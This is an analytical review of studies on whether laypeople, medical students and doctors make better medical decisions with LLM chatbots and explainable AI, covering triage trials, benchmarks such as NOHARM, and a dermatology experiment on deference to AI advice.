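For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action, which could be self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

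The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants then chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

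| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

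On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and all the groups tended to underestimate the urgency of the case.

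The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy was lost in the conversation itself. Wrong guesses weren't penalized, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances of a match than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. The control group may also have had a small advantage, since the scenarios were based on British clinical guidelines and the NHS website probably describes the same conditions in similar terms. Neither point explains why people did no better at choosing where to go for help, which only required picking one of five options.

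### Where the conversations broke down

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. These details would have pointed towards gallstones, and they were all in the scenario the participant had just read. A real patient would feel where it hurt, but might be no more likely to realise that the location mattered.

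Two participants with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues cite the pair as an example of inconsistent advice. However, only the participant sent to emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of a bleed around the brain, the condition in the scenario. The other participant left out an important detail, but GPT-4o also reassured someone with alarming symptoms without asking how the pain began.

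Doctors do not expect patients to know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that doctors have long drawn out the missing facts through history-taking, the interview in which they ask about the illness. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking questions leaves patients to work out which facts matter. Some Oxford participants made this harder by asking closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss.

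The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct response and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another case, the model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although all the participants were in the United Kingdom. Some participants recovered from errors like these. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, one person steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

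Even so, a relevant condition appeared in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, about twice as often as in participants' final answers. Many participants therefore left out a relevant condition that had already come up in their conversation. Command R+ named a relevant condition in conversation more often than the other two models, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions.

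### Poor discernment and underreliance

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement improved the selection by less than 5 percentage points. These figures don't measure how often participants accepted the models' suggestions, and some participants may have listed conditions the chatbot never mentioned. Still, participants seem to have had little ability to tell the good suggestions from the bad.

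Participants who copied down every condition the chatbot named would have been marked correct roughly 69% of the time, because that is how often it named a relevant one. Actual participants scored about half that or less. At least half of those who were shown a relevant condition therefore left it out, which is underreliance. Participants probably overrelied on the chatbot as well, since most of the conditions they listed were wrong and many of these presumably came from it.

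People can ignore correct advice without distrusting it. A GP who worked on the trial explains in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they summarised their answers. When a paragraph names three conditions, one of them dangerous, the reader has to decide which deserves attention. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' triage advice, describes single replies that mix self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, so that the user can't tell what to do next. A participant who acted only on the self-care tips in such a reply would have followed some of the advice but ignored the most important part.

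Participants tended to be more confident in their judgment of a case's urgency when it was correct. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although GPT-4o had not helped them choose better. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, two appeared to have treated the chatbot like a person, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant held back information and used it later to test the model's suggestions.

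A German trial found no benefit from ChatGPT even without the problem of incomplete messages. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 laypeople read real patients' descriptions of their symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw a result based on the complete description, either from ChatGPT or from Ada, a symptom-checker app, and chose again. The share of correct choices barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada.

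Laypeople can therefore benefit from automated advice in some circumstances. The researchers had chosen Ada because it was one of the best-performing apps in earlier studies, and it solved 19 of the 27 cases. ChatGPT's advice, from March 2024, may have been worse than Ada's. Its form may also have mattered. In interviews for the same study, some of the 24 people who used one of the two systems complained of generic responses or found the amount of information overwhelming. They also said they accepted a recommendation because it fitted what they already knew. People in the rating studies seem to have judged answers the same way.

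*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models made the right triage decision 57.8% to 76.0% of the time and laypeople 47.3% to 62.4%. The potential gain from following a language model was therefore modest at the time, and because the ranges overlap, a fairly capable layperson would have gained little from deferring to one of the weaker models.

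### Whether newer models have closed the gap

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI responded that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since fixed some of the problems. Axios reported in January that OpenAI's GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions, which should help when users leave out symptoms.

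A large Google study supports the idea that asking questions helps. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered a symptom-assessment chatbot to users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned 13,917 users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked a series of questions or kept the conversation going before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that 1,228 participants said they had received from a health care provider.

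The versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. Versions that followed the standard questions doctors learn performed about as well as those that chose their own. On 517 of the cases, the chatbot's lists were significantly more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, though these doctors couldn't ask their own questions.

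People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres et al., 2025) reports four Google studies with 163 participants in total. Participants valued being asked for details even when this delayed the answer by several turns, and they rated a chatbot that actively sought details as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one.

None of this shows that users now make better decisions. Breda and colleagues counted a list as accurate if the right diagnosis was among its top five. A user still has to work out which diagnosis applies and what to do, and the Oxford participants did poorly at this. The Oxford researcher writes in the Gavi article that studies of triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain, but cites no new trial with members of the public.

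A trial with 101 American physicians provides some indirect evidence. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found that physicians who used GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If trained doctors overlook good advice from a much better model, laypeople probably do too. Models that ask more questions have probably reduced the part of the gap that comes from missing information, but the part that comes from choosing among suggestions may well persist.

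### How often current systems err

Poor discernment does more harm the more often the advice is wrong. The best-known recent estimate of how often that happens comes from a test of ChatGPT Health at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 versions, the system had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department immediately. Under-triage means advice that is less urgent than the case requires, and over-triage means advice that is more urgent.

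ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). All 64 came from only four case descriptions, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the system under-triaged none. The 52% rate therefore can't be applied to emergencies in general. The test suggests a narrower weakness in cases where the danger lies in how the illness is developing. In one asthma case, the system pointed out an early sign of failing breathing and then explained it away.

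The system also erred in the other direction, sending 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor, though none to the emergency department. Its advice also depended on how the user described the case. In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13% of responses when a friend's or relative's reassurance was added, compared with 3% without it. Nearly all the advice in those cases stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable, but a frightened patient who repeats a spouse's "it's probably nothing" may influence the chatbot's advice without realising it.

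The system's suicide warnings were harder to predict. For one young man with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results. Users have no way to learn when they can rely on such warnings.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the method, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that the company built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was still improving the system before a broader release. The criticism is fair, because Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single letter as the answer and told the system not to ask clarifying questions. They argue that their tidy descriptions, if anything,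 made the task easier, because real users leave things out. In the Oxford conversations, users did leave things out, but they sometimes supplied the missing details when a chatbot asked. The Mount Sinai test can't show which effect is larger, because no patients took part in it.

In a reanalysis, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that the form of the answer has a large effect on the result. They gave the same 60 cases to six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, either in the original wording or rewritten in a patient's voice, and asked the models to answer with either a letter or an ordinary written reply. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work.

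| Under-triage in the four emergency cases | Answer as a letter | Written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

Among the written replies to the patient-style messages, every one counted as under-triage advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner. For ketoacidosis without test results, the replies usually advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. This counted as under-triage because the language models that graded the replies scored only the main recommendation. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the replies considered this advice safe and disagreed with the original verdict that the asthma case required the emergency department.

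In an earlier version of their reanalysis, Fraile Navarro and colleagues blamed the test format rather than the models' ability. They have since withdrawn that claim, partly because across all 60 cases the models did slightly worse with patient-style messages and written replies (78.7% correct) than with the original test (81.8%). The 52% figure is clearly a poor estimate of how often current systems fail in emergencies, but the reanalysis does not show that they are safe. In about 60% of the written replies, the decision to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. Such advice can be medically sound and still fail if the patient has no ketone meter or remembers only the reassuring part.

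*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports lower error rates in another recent test, which used questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. With only 50 cases per model, these percentages are imprecise.

Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark measures harm across a wider range of decisions. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, along with 1,000 variants. Specialists and other doctors rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. Wu and colleagues then checked which actions each AI system recommended or left out. Depending on the system, following the advice as if it were complete could have caused severe harm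 in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a crucial test. Laypeople seem to judge advice by whether it fits what they already believe, which may help them spot a false statement about chest pain but does not help them notice that a test is missing. The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because its automatic grader often counted implied advice as missing and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The cases were also doctors' questions about puzzling patients, so the rates do not apply directly to the public's questions. The paper includes the trial with physicians, but no laypeople took part.

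Error rates from tests without users also poorly predict what users will decide. For several of the Oxford scenarios, models scored above 80% on related questions from medical licensing exams, while fewer than 20% of the participants using them answered correctly. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to people's results.

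### What people say they do with the advice

Many people turn to chatbots when deciding whether to seek care, which is when a mistake about urgency would matter most. *CARE-Bench* cites KFF's finding that 41% of Americans who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. Much less is known about what they do next. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments and surveys on symptom assessment had mostly measured what people intended to do, and seldom whether they followed the advice or sought care.

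Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online about their past behaviour. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 30 said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had cross-checked it, so at least 18 followed it without cross-checking. This does not establish overreliance, because the survey did not record whether the advice was right. People also followed and cross-checked chatbot advice less often than information from search engines, health websites, forums and social media, so they weren't treating chatbots with special deference. They may have checked less because they acted less, or because many of the questions were trivial.

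Chinese patients' accounts suggest that they often use a doctor's opinion to check what AI tells them. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms and then surveyed 546 others. When the AI and a doctor disagreed on minor matters, such as the choice of medication, interviewees typically asked questions or consulted another doctor rather than rejecting medical authority. Ding and Wang do not say how many interviewees had experienced such a disagreement.

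One interviewee faced a more serious disagreement between the AI and a doctor. The AI suggested that a radiating pain could be shingles, while the doctor, who saw no rash, recommended a breast examination. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the examination found nothing wrong with the breast. Afterward, the patient trusted the first doctor less. The patient relied on the AI enough to keep asking but left the decision to a professional, which is a sensible way to use advice of unknown quality, though it requires access to a second doctor.

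Many interviewees hid their use of AI from their doctors because they feared seeming distrustful. One who dreaded losing a tooth learned from a chatbot that irrigation (rinsing out the infected area) might be an alternative, and persuaded the dentist to try it. A doctor who doesn't know that a suggestion came from a chatbot can still judge the suggestion, but can't correct whatever else the chatbot told the patient.

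In the survey, people who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also reported more "calibrated illness appraisal", meaning they felt better able to judge how serious their symptoms were. Ding and Wang did not compare anyone's judgement with a correct answer, so this is not a measure of calibrated trust. Participants also had to have seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous six months, so the sample could not include an important group, people whom a chatbot's false reassurance had kept from seeing one for that whole period.

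## Laypeople, medical students and doctors compared

Testing whether medical training protects people from bad AI advice requires giving people with different amounts of training the same kind of advice, some of it wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, with 623 laypeople, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians. They concluded that laypeople followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, while experienced physicians used its correct advice and resisted its errors. The results for laypeople are fairly solid, but those for physicians are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the physicians' task left few ways for bad advice to affect their scores.

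*Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026. Lead author Orson Xu gives its two main figures for laypeople in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news item from Xu's department, Columbia University's DBMI. Both figures match the preprint, which reports the results in more detail.

### How the experiments worked

Each layperson looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They first studied a tutorial on the checklist doctors use for suspicious moles, which covers features such as asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours. An AI system also classified every photograph. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant, which was close to its normal accuracy.

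The physicians and medical students had a much harder task. They also saw 12 photographs, but had to type in up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first. Ten of the cases were eczema, a rash called pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease, or a cancer of immune cells in the skin. The other two came from a pool of 30 common skin diseases. The AI was right on an average of 9.5 of the 12 cases. It scored this high because the researchers selected images that it got right. In testing, its accuracy had averaged 48% across the four main conditions.

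All participants saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence level. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles both images and text, wrote these explanations but played no part in the diagnosis. The researchers gave it the AI's diagnosis and told it to list only reasons it was certain of and to say nothing else. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V therefore had to argue for it and could not express doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident.

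The timing of the advice also varied. Some participants answered on their own, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. Others saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answers after it disappeared. The before-and-after results in the next three parts come from the first group.

### What AI advice did for laypeople

Laypeople's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms about harmless moles. Their accuracy on those moles rose by 11 percentage points. Their accuracy on melanoma rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

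The average also combines a gain from correct advice with a larger loss from wrong advice. The last column of this table shows how often the AI would have to be right for the gain to offset the loss.

| What laypeople saw | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points | 63% |
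| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| With LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The LLM explanations produced both the largest gain when the AI was right (13.4 points) and the largest loss when it was wrong (21.1 points). The AI was right on ten of the 12 images, so the net change was (10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1), or about 7.7 points, which is the overall improvement that Xu and colleagues report. If the AI is right on a share *p* of images, the net change is 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is about 61%. The same explanations would have produced a net loss of almost 4 points with an AI that was right half the time, and a net gain of nearly 12 points with one that was right 95% of the time.

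These projections assume that people would react to each piece of advice as they did in the experiment, but they might react differently. A worse AI would probably make more obvious mistakes, and people might catch more of them. But it would also fail on easier images, which people more often get right on their own, so its wrong advice could spoil more correct answers. The break-even point is therefore only a rough indication that a mediocre AI can do net harm.

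The break-even points are nearly the same for all four displays because the LLM explanations increased the gain and the loss in similar proportions. The explanations seem to have made people more deferential to the AI without making the loss much larger relative to the gain. At the effect sizes in the table, people do better overall with an LLM explanation than with a bare diagnosis if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But an average over all images counts every error equally, even though mistaking a melanoma for a mole is far more dangerous than the reverse.

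There is moderately strong evidence that LLM explanations are more persuasive than a bare diagnosis. The difference between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with LLM explanations (p = 0.03), but neither the extra gain from right advice nor the extra loss from wrong advice was statistically significant on its own.

In Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says laypeople improved because they relied on the models more, and points out that wrong advice hurt them more than right advice helped. This could happen even if they accepted wrong advice no more readily than right advice, because they were right about 70% of the time unaided and so had more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix. If they started at 70% on both kinds of image, the LLM group changed about 45% of its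 wrong answers when the AI was right (13.4 out of 30) and about 30% of its right answers when the AI was wrong (21.1 out of 70). That would show some discernment, though not much. It would show none if the images that fooled the AI were also hard for people, and participants had started at about 38% on them.

Laypeople had trouble judging the quality of the explanations, which three dermatologists rated for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, poor LLM explanations still improved lay accuracy by about 10 points more than poor heat maps or poorly matched images did. When the AI was wrong, LLM explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

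GPT-4V rarely invented features that weren't in the picture, so checking its explanations for false statements would not have helped much. In one case the AI mistook an abnormal but non-cancerous mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match in shape. Asymmetry is on the checklist that participants had just learned, so the explanation gave them a familiar reason to accept the wrong answer.

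Laypeople who reported experience of skin disease were almost 7 points more confident in their answers than other laypeople, but no more accurate. They were more likely to defer to the AI in one analysis, but a second showed no clear difference.

Xu and colleagues also trained the AI to perform about equally well on light and dark skin. With its help, the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin shrank from 3.3 points to 1.7 for laypeople and from 4.6 to 2.9 for physicians, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

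### Why the physicians' results are hard to interpret

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. With the AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians relied on their own training when the advice was wrong.

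Another explanation is that the physicians had very few correct answers for the AI to overturn. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time averages about 0.3 right answers on the two or three cases that the AI gets wrong, while a layperson who is right 70% of the time averages 1.4 on two such images. If all 153 physicians had judged first, they would have had about 44 such answers between them. The real number was smaller because some of them saw the AI's answer first.

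Accuracy also doesn't capture most of the overreliance possible in this task. Suppose a physician mistakes Lyme disease for ringworm, then switches to eczema on the AI's advice. The physician has followed wrong advice, but both answers are wrong, so the score doesn't change. This can't happen when there are only two options, because a layperson who switches to the AI's wrong answer must have given up the right one.

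The answer form also protected physicians, because they could list the AI's diagnosis without giving up their own. Many seem to have done so, since the AI improved their three-diagnosis score twice as much as their first-choice score. Listing a doubtful suggestion second is reasonable practice. But laypeople had to give a single answer, so the form, rather than expertise, may explain part of the difference between the groups.

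The physicians may have been able to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but a rough calculation shows that physicians who couldn't would have produced similar results. To gain 21.5 points overall when the AI was right about 80% of the time, physicians must have gained about 27 points on the cases where it was right. They had started out wrong on about 88% of cases, so they replaced roughly 30% of their wrong first choices with the AI's right ones. If they had been just as willing to replace right first choices with the AI's wrong ones, their accuracy on the cases where it was wrong would have fallen by only 3.5 points (30% of 11.5). So few answers could have changed in this way that the experiment could easily have missed a fall of that size.

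Doctors who start with more right answers still abandon some of them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians whose first answer was right abandoned it about 35% of the time when an LLM disagreed.

The physicians also rejected most of the AI's correct advice. After they saw its diagnosis, their first choice was right in about a third of cases. The AI was right in nearly four-fifths, so copying it would have more than doubled their score. Their resistance to its wrong advice is therefore weaker evidence of good judgment.

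There is also some doubt about who took part. The researchers recruited physicians through hospitals and online medical networks, and their statistical tables include a category for physicians under 18. At least one participant therefore gave a wrong age or was not a physician. This probably affected few responses, but some groups were small enough for a few to matter.

### What the medical students add

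The lay and physician tasks were not comparable, so Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to medical students. They report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The task can't explain this difference, because both groups had the same cases, advice and answer form. The difference is therefore the study's best evidence that clinical experience makes people defer less to the AI.

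Physicians may simply have been more suspicious of all advice, so this result doesn't show that experience makes people more discerning. Telling these explanations apart would require each group's acceptance rates for right and wrong diagnoses, including cases where the person's own answer was already wrong.

A more serious problem is that the study's main measure of deference can include people who ignore the AI entirely. It counted participants as "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong, but someone could get those few cases wrong without help. On this measure, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, after adjusting for other characteristics (p = 0.04).

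How often someone who ignores the AI is still counted as deferential depends on their skill. A layperson who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would miss both relevant images 9% of the time, while a physician who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all two or three relevant cases about 74% of the time. Most such physicians would therefore be counted as deferential.

This could account for the whole difference between students and physicians. If students were right 8% of the time without the AI, those who ignored it would receive the label about 81% of the time, 7 percentage points more often than physicians who ignored it. The researchers adjusted for self-reported knowledge of skin disease, but not for how well each person did without the AI.

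The same problem affects another of the study's conclusions, that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential laypeople were right 65.8% of the time before seeing the advice, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Over 12 images, that is a difference of less than one correct answer. The two images that the AI got wrong could account for the whole gap, because people who misjudged them after seeing the advice were more likely to have misjudged them before. Among physicians, the gap was 19 points, and being right even once when the AI was wrong was a sign of unusual skill.

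Deference also helped the weaker laypeople on balance. Their accuracy rose by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the non-deferential group, and the difference in accuracy between the groups was no longer statistically significant. For someone who is right two-thirds of the time, following an AI that is right five-sixths of the time is a good policy, provided the AI's errors are no more dangerous than their own.

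The data don't show that resilience rose steadily with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI describes it as having "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". In the analysis of physicians and students together, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. The difference was only 4 points for people with five to ten years and 3 points for those with more than 20, and neither was significant. Self-reported knowledge of skin disease was a better predictor, associated with a 7-point lower share of deferential participants. Scores on a short reasoning test, made up of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were also a better predictor, with each extra point associated with a 4-point lower share. Some of the apparent effect of medical expertise may therefore come from a habit of double-checking.

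The students' results also leave the original comparison between laypeople and physicians unresolved, because those two groups did different tasks. Laypeople could hardly be expected to name 34 skin diseases, but physicians could easily have sorted melanomas from moles. They would presumably have started with many more right answers than the laypeople, so any fall in accuracy would have been visible.

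### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues found that more participants were deferential when they saw the AI's advice before forming their own opinion. The share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher among laypeople, on average, and 19 points higher among physicians who saw LLM explanations. Columbia's account presents the effect on physicians as the weak point in their resilience. The finding suggests that users should form their own opinion before they see the AI's.

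None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. The adjusted difference was 12 points (p = 0.15) for physicians with LLM explanations and close to zero for physicians who saw only the diagnosis. The study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, an average of 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people.

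People who judged first and people who saw the AI first also ended up about equally accurate. Their final scores differed by half a point among laypeople and 2 points among physicians, and both differences could be chance. The order could still have affected deference without changing final scores, if seeing the AI first led people to accept more right advice as well as more wrong advice. The data are consistent with this but do not establish it.

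One result suggests that advice is hard to set aside once someone has seen it. Laypeople who saw the AI's output on their first pass through the images went through them again with it hidden, and their accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. They may have remembered their earlier answers or come to see the images as the AI had described them. The evidence for physicians' resilience comes from people who had committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A doctor who opens a chatbot before thinking through a case is in a less favourable position.

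### Checking an explanation or learning from it

According to Xu, the groups differ because they use the same text for different purposes. Physicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's reasons with what they know. Laypeople have little to compare the reasons with, so "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". For example, a physician who reads that a rash has a scaly border can ask whether other diseases also cause scaly borders, but a layperson may not know that other diseases are possible.

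This is plausible and fits the results for laypeople, who followed LLM explanations that dermatologists considered poor. It also fits the earlier finding that people judge chatbot answers by whether they match what they already believe. Experts do this too, but their beliefs are more accurate. However, the study did not test the mechanism directly, because it did not ask participants how they used the explanations or track which parts they read.

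Laypeople and physicians read different explanations in the experiments, although Xu says in Zewe's article that a non-expert can form an opinion from "that exact same explanation" that a clinician would check. The researchers asked GPT-4V to write one version for a layperson, following the mole checklist, and another for a medical professional with basic knowledge of dermatology. The lay explanations may have been more persuasive partly because they used criteria from a tutorial that participants had just completed.

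The LLM explanations improved physicians' accuracy the least, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the diagnosis alone. This is unexpected if physicians were using the explanations to check the AI, because good explanations should have helped them recognise good advice. The difference could be chance. If it is real, physicians may have become more sceptical of the AI in general when it came with a paragraph of text, which would protect them from errors but also make them miss some right answers.

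Physicians' confidence gives the mechanism some support. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with LLM explanations and 0.08 without the AI. The explanations seem to have helped physicians recognise which of their answers were likely to be right, even if they gained fewer right answers. This result also comes from a small group. The correlation compares physicians with one another, so it shows that the more confident ones were more accurate, but not that each physician knew which cases to doubt.

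Specialists may be better able to use explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with a plain AI diagnosis and 82.7% when it came with an explanation. Primary care physicians have medical training, but dermatologists have spent years judging skin lesions, and that experience might make an AI's reasons more useful to them. Still, only 34 of the dermatologists improved with explanations, while 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

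### Other studies that include both groups

An older study also suggests that medical experts react more strongly to an AI's mistakes. Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, asked 156 people, some with training in medicine or dermatology, how confident they were in an AI's labels for pictures of skin lesions. Nine of the ten labels were right, but the researchers deliberately made the sixth one wrong.

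| Average confidence | First five labels (right) | Sixth label (wrong) | Last four labels (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 69% | 60% | 67% |
| Medical experts | 78% | 56% | 64% |

The experts' confidence fell by 22 points on the wrong label, compared with 9 for the whole sample, which included them. The larger drop suggests better discernment, and unlike in Xu and colleagues' experiments, experts and non-experts did the same task. But with only one wrong label, it is impossible to tell whether the experts recognised the error or merely found that lesion harder to classify. They were also still more confident than not in the wrong answer.

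The experts remained wary afterwards. Their confidence in the last four labels was 14 points lower than in the first five, even though all nine were right. A single bad experience may push experts towards underreliance. The AI's explanations, which were computer-generated example images, instead raised participants' confidence in the wrong label by about 22%, more than for any of the right ones. In a separate task, participants used such images to choose between two labels for an unlabelled picture. Medical specialists got 91% right and people without medical knowledge 79%. But nobody had to make a decision about the wrongly labelled picture, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the AI's mistake.

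Comparisons that use written answers, which are closer to what people get from a chatbot, are smaller still. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 30 questions from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models about equally well.

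This suggests that physicians notice differences in quality that laypeople miss, but the two groups answered different questions. Physicians rated accuracy, completeness, urgency and harm, while laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were. Three answers could be equally clear and still differ in accuracy. For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete harder to understand. For Gemini, however, laypeople placed more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate.

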